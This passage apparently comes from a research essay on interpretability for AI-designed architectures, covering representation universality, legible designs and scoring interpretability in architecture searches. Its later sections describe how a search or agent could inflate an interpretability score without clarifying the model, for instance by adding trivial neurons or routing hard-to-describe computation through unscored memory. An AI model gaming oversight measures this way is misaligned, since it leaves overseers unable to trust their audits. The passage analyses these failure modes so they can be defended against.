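Measurements can also overstate how similar models are. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a strong form of universality, says that models converge on a shared picture of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that much of the evidence for this came from how researchers measured similarity. The scores that unrelated models get by chance depend on the models' width. They also depend on depth, because choosing the best match from more layers raises the score by chance. This may slightly inflate Mamba's scores, since Wang and colleagues searched 24 layers of Mamba for each match but only 12 layers of a second Pythia.

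After correcting for both effects, the study found that global similarity no longer rose clearly with scale, but local similarity still did. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Two models might both place "wolf" nearest to "dog", but one might put them twice as far apart as the other does. An analyst could then expect to find the same concepts in a new model, but not to reuse the directions from an old one.

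There is little evidence from designs other than Mamba. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained one shared dictionary on a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary transformer. The dictionary explained about 87% of the variance in their activations, and some features belonged to only one model, but the study did not check what the features meant. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capitals in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that a fixed-size memory forces unrelated things together. But this is a single pair of features, and Pythia's dictionary had almost three times as many entries, which by itself gives a feature more room to specialise.

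Researchers could test universality on an AI-designed architecture by training it and two transformers with different seeds on the same text, then comparing how many of the first transformer's features appear in each of the other two models. If far fewer appeared in the new model than in the second transformer, or if matching features affected the output differently, the new design would have changed what the model learns as well as how it computes. Even if universality held, a tool wouldn't work on an architecture that lacks the structure the tool needs, but analysts would know what to look for.

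### Legibility as a design goal

MoSSAIC assumes that nobody asks for interpretable designs. Barez and colleagues describe research that aims to produce them. They see superposition as something that permissive architectures allow and that designers can therefore restrict. One approach limits how many weights or activations can take part in a computation. Another changes the basic operations so that analysts study transformations instead of static features.

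The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained are the clearest success, but making their circuits small lowered their capability and meant that training took much more compute. Ordinary chips make this worse because they save little time when the zeros in a matrix are scattered.

Other legible designs sacrifice much less performance. The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied barely reduced a small model's performance, and squared ReLU came from a search that selected only for efficiency. So how much capability a model loses for legibility depends on the design, and agents that can test thousands of small models are well placed to look for designs that lose less. If a long search of that kind still left legible models well behind at every size, the competition argument would apply in full, and few developers would use them.

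### Scoring interpretability in a search

A search for legible designs needs a score, and optimisation exploits faults in scores, as happened in Thompson's experiment. The fitness measure rewarded a difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The instrument that measured these averages responded slightly differently to the two tones, by about 0.7% judging from the correction that Thompson later applied. A plain wire from input to output would therefore have received some fitness score despite doing nothing, and without the correction the search got stuck on such circuits.

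An interpretability score could fail in the same way. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, a language model writes a description of each, and 600 of the descriptions predict the neuron's activity well, giving a score of 60%. A new design adds 1,000 neurons that each detect one common word and barely affect the output. Now 1,600 of 2,000 descriptions work and the score is 80%, although nobody understands the model any better. Selecting designs by this score would favour such additions even if no agent intended them. ASI-ARCH's marks for elegance are even easier to satisfy, because they depend on how a design looks to a judge rather than how well anyone can explain the trained model.

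A better score would measure how much of the model's performance remains when each neuron's activity is replaced with what its description predicts. Adding extra neurons would then not raise the score. But a design could still raise it by moving computation that is hard to describe into a part that the score doesn't cover, such as a recurrent state. Barez and colleagues warn about the same gap in ordinary safety work, where a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no deceptive circuit can't conclude that there is none. They also point out that a dictionary can reproduce activations accurately without computing them the way the model does. A search that rewarded accurate reconstruction could therefore improve its score without making the model's computation any clearer.

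Thompson planned to keep evolved circuits from depending on the quirks of one chip by testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and voltages. A search for interpretable models could similarly score designs with several interpretability tools and reserve others for auditors, who would use them to look for hidden behaviours planted in the winning designs. If scores rose from one generation to the next but the auditors found no more of the planted behaviours than before, the search would be raising its scores without making the models easier to interpret.

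Instead of using scores, a search could impose fixed rules, such as requiring every layer to add its output to a single residual stream. This would be easy to check in the code. However, an agent might follow the rule and still send most of the information through some other memory, so the rule would have to cover every route by which one token or layer can affect another.
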